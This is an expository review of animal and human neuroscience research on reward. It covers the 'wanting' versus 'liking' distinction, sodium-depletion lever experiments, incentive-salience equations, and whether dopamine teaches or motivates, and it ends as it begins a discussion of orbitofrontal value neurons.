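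Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, an area deep in the brain, makes rats eat avidly. In an earlier experiment that Berridge and Robinson recount, it did not increase the rats' positive reactions to taste, and if anything it increased their negative ones.

If the stimulated rats ate more but "liked" the food less, a single process that raises or lowers both together cannot explain the result, just as it could not explain the double dissociation in the maze experiments. But this argument depends on the increase in negative reactions being real. The stimulation also affected many systems besides dopamine.

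### Opioid sites that change "liking"

Opioids have a clearer effect on "liking" than dopamine does. Morphine injected into the shell, or outer part, of the nucleus accumbens increases rats' positive reactions to sweet tastes. *‘Liking’ and ‘wanting’ food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hedonic hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, where opioid stimulation amplifies "liking".

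Opioids that increase "liking" usually make animals eat more too, so they do not show that "liking" can change without a change in pursuit. Damage to the ventral pallidum also reduces both "liking" and eating. The closest result to a change in "liking" alone comes from the dopamine-depleted rats, which had eaten nothing voluntarily for four weeks but still reacted more positively to sugar when given diazepam. The evidence that dopamine can change pursuit without changing "liking" is therefore stronger than the evidence that the brain has two fully independent systems.

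### What the reactions reveal about pleasure

Taste reactivity does not measure conscious pleasure. Rats with a disconnected forebrain and human infants born without most of the forebrain still react to tastes, though both may feel nothing. Berridge and Robinson use "liking" for an underlying reaction that normally produces conscious pleasure but can occur without it. The match with human ratings supports this interpretation for taste. Taste reactivity cannot measure how much a rat enjoys cocaine or the company of another rat, so conclusions about those rewards need other evidence.

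Researchers have also disagreed about whether the test shows an effect of dopamine. Linda Parker and her colleagues reported that pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors, reduced positive reactions to sugar during long infusions. A later collaborative study found no change during the first minute, then a gradual decline in both positive and negative reactions. A loss of pleasure should not reduce reactions to a bitter taste, so the researchers concluded that the drug made it harder for rats to keep moving.

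Measurements of licking provide stronger evidence for the older view. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that drugs that block D2 dopamine receptors made rats lick sugar solution in shorter bursts. Diluting the solution has the same effect, which suggests that the drugs made it less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* objects that a licking rat must approach the food and choose to drink, so a loss of "wanting" could also shorten the bursts. This explanation is reasonable, but accepting it leaves much of the animal evidence about "liking" dependent on a single kind of test.

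### Evidence from people

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and often leaves patients apathetic. But in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge report that even apathetic patients give normal ratings of how much they like sugar and milkshakes.

Drug studies mostly support the separation between wanting and liking. Pimozide reduced people's ratings of how much they wanted amphetamine, but not how much they liked it. Pergolide, which stimulates dopamine receptors, made cocaine users want cocaine more but lowered their ratings of how much they liked it. But in one study that Berridge and Robinson review, a dopamine blocker reduced both the craving that cocaine users felt while watching a video about the drug and, by a smaller amount, the "high" they felt.

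A person may also choose a drug without noticing any benefit from it. In an experiment described by Robinson and Berridge, cocaine users could press one button for a saline infusion or another for a very low dose of cocaine. They said that both buttons delivered a placebo, and the cocaine had no detectable effect on the heart or circulation, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. Their choices could also reflect a learned preference for one button, since the experiment did not measure whether the button or drug had become attractive.

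Conscious wanting and liking can also change separately without drugs. Weber, Kahnt and colleagues (2018), in *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, asked 28 people to rate everyday items before and after a game in which they won half of them. After the game, people's wanting ratings fell only for the items they had won, and their liking ratings fell only for the items they had lost. Across all items, the two ratings still correlated closely, at about 0.8.

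Robinson and Berridge use the distinction to explain addiction. Their theory, first published in 1993, holds that repeated, intermittent use of a drug makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and to cues associated with it. This sensitisation can last for months or years after they stop taking it. Cues such as the sight of the drug then trigger stronger "wanting", even if the person enjoys the drug less than before. Robinson and Berridge think this explains why people can relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

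George Koob and others developed a rival theory that people with an addiction take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that people also relapse when they are not in distress. They also suggest that withdrawal can increase "wanting", which would make the two explanations hard to separate in practice.

### Rolls's objection

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) ties pursuit and pleasure more closely together. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that the same genes and brain systems define a basic reward, such as a sweet taste, for both motivation and emotion. In his account, an animal is in a motivational state when it acts to obtain a reward it anticipates, and in an emotional state when it receives the reward or fails to. This shared definition would explain why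 animals generally enjoy what they work for, without a second system to keep pursuit and pleasure aligned.

Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. The depleted rats would not eat food placed in front of them, so by this definition food was no longer a reward for them, yet they still reacted positively to sugar. Rolls could reply that these reactions are not emotions. He considers automatic responses, such as salivating at a bell, a poor model of emotion because they do not involve acting to reach a goal. The rats' reactions changed after illness, so they were not fixed reflexes, but salivation also changes with learning.

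His central claim is compatible with the depletion results even without that reply. The toxin may have damaged only the brain systems that turn information about reward into action, leaving intact those that identify sugar as good. The results would then rule out a single process that produces both pursuit and pleasure, but not a shared definition of what counts as a reward. The effects of natural changes in need fit a shared definition well. In an experiment discussed in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a shortage of salt increased rats' "wanting" in response to a salt cue as well as their "liking" for salt.

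## Wanting that departs from learned value

An agent that learns by temporal-difference updates revises its estimate of a cue's value only after it meets the cue again and experiences what follows, so a change in its needs doesn't immediately change the estimate. Animals can respond to such a change sooner, and Berridge traces the usual explanation to two psychologists. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivational properties of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that how strongly the cue attracts the animal depends on the animal's bodily state at that moment, just as food is more rewarding during hunger.

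A good test of this idea uses a state the animal has never been in. Hunger is a poor choice because a laboratory rat has been hungry many times and may have learned a separate value for the cue in that state. A shortage of sodium works well because laboratory diets contain so much salt that rats almost never run short.

### The first shortage of salt

Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum of rats trained with three tones. One tone was followed by a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as seawater, which rats find disgusting. Another was followed by sugar solution, and the third by nothing. During training, only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly.

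The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that gave them a strong appetite for salt by the next day. They played the tones without any liquid, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. The neurons responded to the salt tone at least as strongly as to the sugar tone. Their responses to the other two tones did not increase.

A rat cannot walk up to a diffuse sound. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that approach movements therefore cannot explain the firing. For the same reason, the recordings could not show whether the tone had become attractive. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, replaced the tones with metal levers that slid out of the chamber wall. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Robinson who helped develop the addiction theory.)

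One lever came before a squirt of the salt solution into the rat's mouth. A second, in the opposite wall, came before sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The 12 rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters induced the rats' first sodium shortage and presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although it had no salt on it and pressing it had never produced any. They treated the sugar lever as before and largely ignored the third one.

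Later that day, the experimenters followed the lever with the salt solution. The rats showed positive facial reactions to the taste 40 times as often as on any earlier day, so the salt had become pleasant, but tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. After five days with free access to salt, the rats had restored their sodium levels and the lever had become much less attractive. This reversal is also hard to explain by a stored value, because the rats' last experiences of the strong solution had been pleasant, and learning from them should have raised the lever's value.

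In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. The salt lever and sodium shortage together raised Fos in part of the nucleus accumbens shell by 1,700% compared with rats in a normal state. In the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, the increase was over 450%. Dayan and Berridge note that the shortage alone produced no significant increase there. This supports Toates's idea that cue and bodily state act together, although the experiment had only 21 rats across four conditions.

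### Adding bodily state to learned value

Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues turned the idea into an equation in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. They start from the temporal-difference value of a state, its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and let a factor κ (kappa) modify the reward:

$$\tilde{V}(s_t) = \tilde{r}(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

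The left side is the cue's incentive value, its momentary power to attract. κ is a positive number that reflects the current state of the body and brain. It equals 1 when that state is the same as during training, and the equation then gives the ordinary learned value. Appetite or a stimulant drug raises κ above 1, while satiety lowers it below 1. The modified reward, r̃, takes one of two forms:

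$$\tilde{r} = \kappa r \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde{r} = r + \log \kappa$$

In the paper's simulations, a cue for intense salt settles at a learned value of −1.3. Suppose no further reward follows, so that this is the whole of r, and a sodium shortage raises κ to 5. With the natural logarithm, the two forms give:

$$-1.3 \times 5 = -6.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -1.3 + \ln 5 \approx +0.31$$

Multiplying by κ makes the salt cue five times as repellent. Adding the logarithm of κ can make it attractive, but only if κ exceeds about 3.7, where the logarithm reaches 1.3. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply when a cue becomes more or less attractive, as a food cue does with hunger, and add when it switches between bad and good.

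Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the ranking too. If three salt solutions had values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the best. Adding ln 5 gives about 1.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the least disgusting one remains the best. Zhang and colleagues argue that addition is closer to what happens when an animal's preferences change sign.

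The equation describes the salt result better than it predicts it, because a researcher has to know that the cue's value will change sign before choosing the additive form. The model also has no rule for calculating κ from, say, the level of sodium in the blood. Zhang and colleagues call the model an incremental step and leave open how the brain determines which of several cues to "want" most.

The equation also doesn't specify which cues κ should affect. If the brain added ln 5 to every cue's value, the third lever's value would rise from 0 to about 1.6, making it more attractive than the salt lever, but the rats actually ignored it. A cue for a bitter taste would also become attractive if its value were −1.3. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues give each appetite its own κ, which acts mainly on cues for the rewards that satisfy it. But a value of −1.3 doesn't identify a cue as predicting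 salt, so the rat must also have stored which outcome the lever predicts.

### Two cues and amphetamine

The salt experiments separate "wanting" from learned value but not from "liking", which a sodium shortage also increases. Amphetamine avoids this problem because it increases only "wanting" for sugar. Zhang and colleagues report another experiment, in which rats learned that one cue always came before a second cue, which came before sugar. The experimenters recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum to see which of the three events produced the strongest response.

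Suppose the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The second cue leads directly to the sugar, so its value in the model is 1, and the first cue's value is 0.9. If amphetamine raises κ to 2, the second cue's incentive value doubles to 2. The first cue's stays at 0.9 because κ acts only on immediate reward, and the first cue leads only to another cue.

A neuron that encodes prediction error should respond most to the first cue, the only one of the three events that is unexpected. A neuron that encodes value should respond most to the sugar, because its value is no longer discounted for delay.

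| What the neuron encodes | Expected order of response, strongest first |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | First cue, second cue, sugar |
| Value | Sugar, second cue, first cue |
| Incentive salience | Second cue, first cue, sugar |

The last row requires an assumption that is not in the equation, which is that "wanting" peaks just before a reward and falls when it arrives. The rats' behaviour gave this some support, since they poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during the second cue than the first.

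After the training, some rats received repeated large doses of amphetamine to sensitise their dopamine systems, then went a month without the drug. The experimenters then tested the rats' neurons with and without a fresh dose. They converted each neuron's responses to the three events into a direction on a circle divided into thirds, one for each event. The direction fell in the third for the event that produced the strongest response. In untreated rats, the average direction pointed to the first cue, as prediction-error coding requires. Sensitisation and a fresh dose each turned it towards the second cue, and the two together turned it furthest.

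The change appeared when the rats first met the second cue in the new state, before they had tasted sugar in that state. The response to sugar did not change. A learned value could have grown only after the rats tasted the sugar again and found it better than expected.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on prediction having peaked at one cue and "wanting" at the other. The extra nose pokes during the second cue do not prove this, because the rats may simply have learned to wait until the sugar was due before going to the dish.

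### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

A cue can also attract one animal but not another, even when both have learned that it predicts food. In a common procedure, a lever slides out for a few seconds and then a food pellet drops into a dish elsewhere in the chamber, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, run to the lever and gnaw it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the dish as soon as the lever appears. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers treat the lever itself as something to pursue.

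Shelly Flagel, Jeremy Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of two selectively bred lines of rats, one that tends to sign-track and one that tends to goal-track. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever during training, as a prediction error would. In the goal-trackers it did not, although they had learned when to go to the dish. The team also trained rats while a drug blocked their dopamine receptors, then tested them without the drug. The goal-trackers had learned their response normally, but the sign-trackers had not learned theirs.

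If every rat predicted the food with the same kind of stored value, the dopamine response should have moved to the lever in both lines. The result suggests that a rat can learn to predict food without this dopamine signal, and that the signal matters more for making the cue attractive than for learning the prediction. However, the two lines may differ in other ways that affect dopamine.

The tendency also depends on the situation. Robinson and Berridge had screened most of their rats with the ordinary pellet procedure before the salt experiment. In the experiment itself, liquid arrived directly in the mouth, so the rats had no dish to visit. The goal-trackers then approached the sugar lever too, and the salt lever became as attractive to them as to the sign-trackers, though there were too few rats to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

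### "Wanting" as a stored value

In 2003, Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed a simpler account, in which a cue's incentive salience is the value the animal has learned for it through temporal-difference learning. As Zhang and colleagues describe this account, dopamine both drives the learning of a cue's value and biases the animal's choices towards cues with high values.

The account explains why drugs that partly block dopamine receptors often weaken rewarded behaviour gradually, as if the rewards had stopped. With a weaker teaching signal, each reward does less to maintain the cue's value. The account also fits sign-trackers, whose dopamine response moves to the cue that attracts them.

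Learned value alone cannot explain why the rats ran to the salt lever. Every earlier pairing of the lever with salt had been unpleasant, so the lever's learned value was negative when they first ran to it.

The amphetamine result is less decisive evidence against the stored-value account, because the drug could have left the values unchanged and strengthened dopamine's effect on choice, which would change behaviour at once. However, the prediction error is largest at the first cue, so that cue should have gained the most if the drug amplified the dopamine signal in proportion to its size, but the second cue gained instead.

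In Wyvell and Berridge's amphetamine experiment, rats pressed the lever more than usual only during the sugar cue, although the drug was still present between cues. This is evidence against another suggestion, that dopamine makes all of an animal's actions more vigorous.

### Working out value from the expected outcome

Dayan and Berridge agree that a stored value cannot explain the salt lever. They contrast two ways of predicting reward. A model-free learner stores a running estimate of how good outcomes have been after a cue, but not what those outcomes were. A model-based learner represents the outcome itself and can work out its value when needed. In their account, the lever reminds the rat of an intensely salty taste, and the brain evaluates that taste given the body's need for sodium, which makes the lever attractive.

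Other experiments also indicate that cues call up particular outcomes. Dayan and Berridge cite work by Peter Holland in which experimenters paired a food's cue with illness while the food was absent, and the animals developed an aversion to the food. The animals could not have connected the illness to that food if the cue had recalled only how good the food was.

But the rats had only ever found the salt solution disgusting, so a model that linked the lever to salt and then looked up salt's remembered value would also have kept them away. The brain must have used the current state of the body to calculate a new value for the remembered taste. Because κ represents this calculation, the explanation requires both the outcome model, which identifies the lever as a cue for salt, and κ, which makes salt attractive.

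Rats do not always manage this revaluation when they work for food. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and later acquired an aversion to the sugar water through illness. They kept pressing until they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge report that rats in their first sodium shortage have likewise failed to perform actions that used to produce salt. They think their own rats behaved differently because they had a distinctive cue in front of them that could become attractive. This fits an earlier finding that sodium-depleted rats pressed a lever more if it had its own distinctive link with salt.

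Some models can revalue an outcome without the animal tasting it again. Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan proposed one that searches through possible future steps and recalculates the value of the outcomes it finds. Zhang and colleagues object that such a model should keep its new goal once found, whereas the pull of a cue fades almost as soon as the cue disappears. This objection holds for a planner that keeps its goals, but a planner that evaluates an outcome only while a cue for it is present would behave as the rats did.

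In a full model of the two-cue experiment, if amphetamine doubled the sugar's worth, the second cue's value would rise from 1 to 2 and the first's from 0.9 to 1.8. In Zhang's equation, only the second cue's value rises, because κ affects only the next reward. The ventral pallidum recordings fit the equation better. They do not rule out a full model, since amphetamine may change how strongly a cue attracts a rat without changing how much the rat expects the sugar to be worth.

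In *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*, Berridge (2023) argues that incentive salience can create desire even for outcomes that an animal remembers as bad and predicts will be bad. The salt experiments clearly support the claim about memory, because all the rats' memories of the taste were bad. Whether the rats also predicted a bad taste depends on what counts as a prediction. A prediction based on stored value would have been of a bad taste, but more than 80% of the rats showed positive facial reactions to the salt lever before they tasted salt again, so they may have expected it to taste good.

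The role of dopamine in this rapid change is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues propose that κ works through brain circuits that use dopamine, and the Fos results are consistent with this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that switching off the nucleus accumbens reduced rats' motivation for salt. Blocking only its dopamine receptors did not change their appetite for salt, although the same drug changed how much water they drank. This experiment measured appetite for salt itself, so a cue for salt might still need dopamine to become attractive.

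## Whether dopamine teaches, motivates or does both

In an agent with an actor and a critic, the prediction error changes the stored values and the policy, so it affects behaviour only when the agent next meets a similar situation. Dopamine fits this teaching role in the blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, where stimulation at the time of reward changed how rats later responded to a cue. Dopamine also seems to have a second role, because amphetamine in the accumbens immediately made rats press harder for sugar, with no reward to learn from. The κ model assumes such an immediate effect, while ANCCR and the learning-rate account are mainly about learning. But amphetamine raises dopamine for many minutes, so this result doesn't show that brief dopamine changes in a normal brain both teach and motivate.

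The neuroscientist Joshua Berke points out that when a cue unexpectedly predicts reward, a single signal can easily both motivate and teach. Suppose a tone raises a rat's estimate of coming reward from 0 to 0.8. The new value can motivate the rat to start working, while the prediction error, also about 0.8, can drive learning. The two quantities differ when nothing surprising happens. When a rat is a few steps from food it fully expects, the value is high and the error is near zero, yet animals often work harder as a reward gets closer.

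Stimulating dopamine neurons just as an animal acts can't separate teaching from motivation. If an experimenter does this each time a rat sets off towards a lever, and the rat makes more trips over the session, the stimulation may have energised each trip as it began, reinforced setting off so that the rat was more likely to do it again, or both. Removing dopamine is ambiguous too. If the brain treats missing dopamine as a constant signal that outcomes are worse than expected, the learned value of every action will gradually fall, and the rat will stop working even if dopamine only teaches.

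### Stimulating at two moments in a trial

Berke's laboratory separated these effects with a task in which a port lit up and a rat poked its nose into it. After about a second, a burst of noise signalled that the rat could move to a port on the left or right. Each side had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of yielding a sugar pellet, and these chances changed from time to time without warning. A click announced each pellet, which the rat collected on the other side of the box. The rats' choices of side showed what they had learned. Their delay before the first poke was a measure of motivation, since they started sooner when recent trials had brought more rewards.

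On a random 30% of trials, the experimenters stimulated midbrain dopamine neurons for half a second. In some sessions they did so as the rat entered the left or right port. The rat was more likely to choose the same side on the next trial, whether or not it had received a pellet. Inhibiting the neurons at that moment made the rat less likely to repeat the choice.

In other sessions the stimulation came when the first port lit up. It had no effect on the next trial's choice, but it changed behaviour on the same trial. Rats that were not already waiting by the ports started sooner, and their median delay fell from 2.64 to 2.16 seconds. They were more likely to set off but didn't run faster. Rats that were already waiting became slightly slower, apparently because the stimulation sometimes made them turn their heads or bodies first.

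Because the stimulated trials were random, the rats could not have learned in advance to start sooner on them. The rats' increased willingness to start was also brief, whereas a lasting change in value should have sustained it. This counts against a reply that a defender of the pure teaching view could make, that the burst instantly raised the stored value of starting and the rat acted on the new value a second later. The result is good evidence for a direct effect, although the extra dopamine matched the response to an unexpected reward, which may be more than a rat normally releases when the port lights up.

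Stimulation at the light also did not change how likely rats were to repeat their previous choice of side. It made them more willing to start work but showed no sign of directing them to a particular port, which a change in the target they were pursuing should do.

### Cell firing and dopamine release

The laboratory also measured dopamine in the accumbens ten times a second during the task. Dopamine rose in steps through each rewarded trial. In all six rats, it followed the value estimated by a temporal-difference model more closely than it followed the model's prediction error.

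Standard recordings can hide this difference because researchers usually correct for drift in the electrode's signal by subtracting the level just before each trial. Suppose a rat's value estimate is 0.25 until a click announces a pellet and raises it to 1. Because the rat got a pellet, its estimate starts the next trial at 0.5, and another click raises it to 1. If dopamine signals prediction error, it should peak at 0.75 after the first click and 0.5 after the second. If it signals value, it should peak at 1 both times but start from a higher level on the second trial. Once researchers subtract the starting level, both accounts predict peaks of 0.75 and 0.5.

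The team therefore compared pairs of rewarded trials about 11 seconds apart, measuring dopamine in both against the baseline from the first. When the first reward was relatively unexpected, dopamine rose before the second trial began but peaked at about the same level, as expected if dopamine encodes value.

If dopamine neurons fire in proportion to prediction error, it is unclear how the dopamine they release could follow value. Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, compared firing and release in the same task. They recorded 27 dopamine neurons in the part of the ventral tegmental area that supplies the inner part, or core, of the nucleus accumbens. They measured release with a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it and with slower chemical sampling.

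The light, the noise and the click all produced bursts of firing and matching rises in dopamine release. The burst at the click was larger when recent rewards had been rare, as a prediction error would be. But release also rose as rats approached the first port and the food, while firing did not. On trials where the rat took more than two seconds to start, release increased before the nose poke in all ten recording sessions. All 25 neurons that fired more after the light came on had firing more closely aligned with the light than with the poke.

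Firing and release also differed over longer periods. Release in the accumbens core followed the rate of reward from minute to minute, but the neurons' average firing was the same whether rewards were frequent or rare. Faster measurements showed that release changed rapidly within and between trials, and that the minute-by-minute samples had averaged these changes together. Those samples therefore need not reflect a slow background signal for motivation, separate from the fast one for learning.

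Mohebi and colleagues conclude that bursts of firing send a learning signal from the midbrain, while mechanisms within the accumbens adjust dopamine release to drive motivation. Earlier experiments found that the amygdala can alter dopamine release in the accumbens even while drugs suppress firing in the ventral tegmental area, which supports the possibility of local control. In *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation*, Mohebi, Collins and colleagues (2023) propose a source of this control, a group of neurons in the accumbens that release acetylcholine.

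The comparison depends on having recorded the neurons responsible for the value-like release, and Mohebi and colleagues acknowledge that it could have come from dopamine neurons they did not sample. A tracer injected into the accumbens core reached 21% of the dopamine neurons in the recording area, which probably underestimates the share that project there because the injections did not fill the core. They also recorded two neurons known to project to the core, and neither changed its average firing with the reward rate.

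### Dopamine ramps

Neuroscientists call the rise in dopamine as an animal nears a reward a ramp. Ramps resemble value, which increases with each step towards a delayed reward. Prediction errors would not produce a ramp in a familiar corridor, because the animal already expects the increase in value at each step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, for example, moving from a position worth 0.81 to one worth 0.9 produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.

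But the prediction error will ramp too if the animal's value estimates rise steeply enough. Suppose four successive positions have values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three moves between them produce errors of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. A ramp alone therefore cannot show whether dopamine represents value or prediction error.

Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, used the virtual corridor described earlier to separate the two accounts. The scene moved past mice at a set speed whether or not they ran, and water arrived at the end. The researchers measured activity in dopamine axons in the ventral striatum and found that a ramp developed over training. They then compared a long and a short jump along the corridor that ended at the same place. If dopamine represented value, it should have reached the same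 level after both jumps. Instead, its peak was 2.25 times as high as the ordinary ramp after the long jump and 1.35 times as high after the short one.

When the scene stopped for five seconds, the dopamine signal fell to its baseline. This fits an error signal, since value was no longer changing, but the mouse might instead have decided that the trial was over and lowered its estimate of value. The speed test avoids that problem because the mouse ends up at the same place at any speed, so the value there should be the same. A faster scene makes value change more per second, which should raise the error. Dopamine activity reached a higher level at double speed and a lower one at half speed.

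In normal trials, models based on value and on error fitted the recordings equally well. The error model fitted far better once the experimenters added jumps, pauses and changes of speed. Kim and colleagues, who published the final version in 2020, also found ramps in the firing of dopamine neurons, contrary to Mohebi's results. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement, because Mohebi's rats had to decide whether to work, while Kim's mice received water without having to run.

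The mouse experiments are a stronger test of whether dopamine signals value or error, because they changed the two separately, while the work with rats relied mainly on a model of the animals' behaviour. The mouse experiments don't explain why the errors persist after learning. In *The role of state uncertainty in the dynamics of dopamine*, Mikhael, Kim and colleagues (2022) propose that the animal is less certain about its next position than its current one, and that this distorts its value estimates and leaves an error even after training.

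In 2019, Mohebi and colleagues objected to an earlier prediction-error account, in which dopamine ramps arise because the animal has a distorted representation of the steps leading to the reward. In their rats, the ramps grew within a short run of rewards, while the error-like responses to cues shrank. A fixed distortion cannot easily explain such rapid changes.

### Ramps from inferred values

A further explanation gives the animal both a slowly learned stored value and a model-based one, which it infers from, for example, its distance to a place where it has recently found food. *Continuous Temporal Difference Learning as a Unifying Theory of Dopamine Function*, a 2026 preprint, uses a fast model-based estimate and a slower stored one to explain both ramps and their gradual disappearance. A related model writes the prediction error as:

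$$\delta = r + \gamma\left[kV_{\text{inferred}}(s') + (1-k)V_{\text{stored}}(s')\right] - V_{\text{stored}}(s)$$

The weight k, between 0 and 1, sets how much the inferred value contributes. The inferred value appears only in the estimate for the new state, because the error is used to correct the stored value of the old state.

Suppose a mouse already knows the way to the food but its stored values are still 0. Let k be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. As the mouse enters positions with inferred values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the errors ramp up from about 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.45. With more training, the stored values rise to match the inferred ones and the errors shrink to zero.

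Dopamine behaved this way in mice that ran between rewards at the two ends of a track. Guru and colleagues reported in 2020 that ramps appeared soon after the mice first found the rewards, faded over extensive training and returned when the rewards changed. Krausz and colleagues reported in 2023 that when a rat in a maze found a reward at a goal, the ramp was larger on its next visit, even if the rat took a different route. Simple temporal-difference learning would have updated only the positions on the route the rat had just taken, whereas learning with a model of the maze can update every route at once.

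Evidence from a simpler task also suggests that inferred value affects the dopamine system. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024, *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*) trained rats to associate a cue with food, then let them eat until the food was less valuable to them. The cue immediately triggered less dopamine release in the accumbens core, before the rats had experienced the cue paired with the devalued food.

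The two-estimate model fits the range of ramp results best, but it assumes that the brain can infer values quickly and does not specify how. Researchers could test it by silencing the connection from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons, which is the model's likely route for inferred value. If the model is right, ramps should then disappear and stored values should develop more slowly.

### Direct effects of the prediction error

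Dopamine may motivate behaviour even if ramps are prediction errors, because what a signal represents does not determine all its effects. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for conditioned responses, such as a mouse's licking after an odour that predicts water. Researchers usually assume that such a response reflects the cue's learned value, and that dopamine can therefore affect it only by changing that value.

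Hennig and colleagues combined analysis of data with computational modelling. Their results favour a model in which the prediction error both updates learned value and directly changes the current response. A simple equation shows the difference:

$$\text{response} = V + b\delta$$

If b is 0, dopamine affects the response only through learning. If b is positive, a burst of dopamine also strengthens the response immediately. With b at 0.5, a cue worth 0.6 would produce a response of 0.6 if the animal fully expected it and 0.9 if it came as a complete surprise.

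The work is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Uchida and Samuel Gershman, two of its four authors, also worked on the virtual-corridor experiments, and they now hold that dopamine can represent prediction error and still invigorate behaviour. This removes one reason for treating dopamine as a value signal, which was that an error signal seemed able to drive only learning.

### Telling a teacher from a signal with two roles

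*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025), a review, accepts that dopamine can affect both learning and movement but argues that its effect on learning is much stronger. The argument rests partly on evidence that dopamine can produce lasting changes in neurons in the striatum, which learning requires. In one experiment, dopamine made connections on these neurons grow only if it arrived within two seconds after another chemical signal.

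Immediate motivation requires a change in the neurons' activity that begins within about a second and then reverses. According to the review, the evidence for such changes is weak. Early experiments applied dopamine in amounts not matched to natural levels, or used electrical stimulation that also activated other chemical systems. In a later experiment, drugs that blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens reduced both its neurons' responses to a reward cue and the rats' lever pressing. But the drugs acted over minutes, too slowly to reveal the effect of a single burst.

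Stimulating dopamine neurons also tends to change movement on only some trials. This is weaker evidence against a motivational role, because a signal that makes an animal more willing to start moving should make movement more likely without triggering it every time.

A better test would keep a cue's learned value constant while changing the prediction error. Suppose a tone always predicts the same amount of juice, but on some trials a light comes on shortly before the tone. The tone has the same value with or without the light, but it causes a much smaller error after the light. If dopamine only teaches, a mouse should lick equally after the tone whether or not the light came first. If the error also drives behaviour, the mouse should lick more when the tone comes without the light.

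Surprise might increase licking for reasons unrelated to dopamine, so the experimenter would also need to suppress the dopamine burst on randomly chosen unannounced trials. If dopamine directly motivates licking, suppressing it would reduce licking on those same trials, whereas any effect through learning would appear only later. Repeating the experiment while preventing dopamine from causing lasting changes in the striatum should eliminate the later effect but not any immediate one.

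To test whether learning is the stronger role, the experimenter would have to compare the sizes of the two effects at the dopamine levels the mouse normally produces.

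## Specific outcomes and general value in the orbitofrontal cortex

A monkey choosing between a raisin and a piece of apple could value both on one scale and take the food with the higher value. Neuroscientists call a signal on such a scale a common-currency value. It allows any two goods to be compared, however different, and can combine a good's quality with its amount and the effort of getting it.

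A cue's value doesn't specify which reward the cue predicts. A cue with a value of 0.9 might predict a raisin or an apple, and an animal that stored only the 0.9 would not know which cues to ignore after eating its fill of raisins. It would also need to know the outcome's identity, meaning which particular outcome to expect. The rats that ran to the salt lever must have known this.

"Value" also has a narrower meaning in this research. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, define economic value as the worth of a single item to the chooser. This is closer to the reward R in reinforcement learning than to V, the sum of all future reward. R and V are nearly the same if each choice leads to one drink and then the trial ends.

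### Inferring worth from choices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers juice A will take one drop of it over one drop of juice B, but will switch if the offer of B is large enough. The switch does not always come at the same ratio, so the experimenters fitted an S-shaped curve to the percentage of choices for B at each ratio. The ratio at which the curve crosses 50% is the relative value of the juices. In one example, a drop of A was worth 4.1 drops of B to the monkey.

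This gives every offer a value in drops of B. The team recorded 931 neurons in area 13, in the central orbitofrontal cortex, and found three groups that tracked different parts of the choice. Offer-value neurons track the value of one of the juices on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. Chosen-value neurons track the value of the juice the monkey takes, whatever its type. Chosen-juice neurons encode which juice the monkey takes, whatever its amount. The table shows what each group would encode if a drop of A were worth exactly 4 drops of B.

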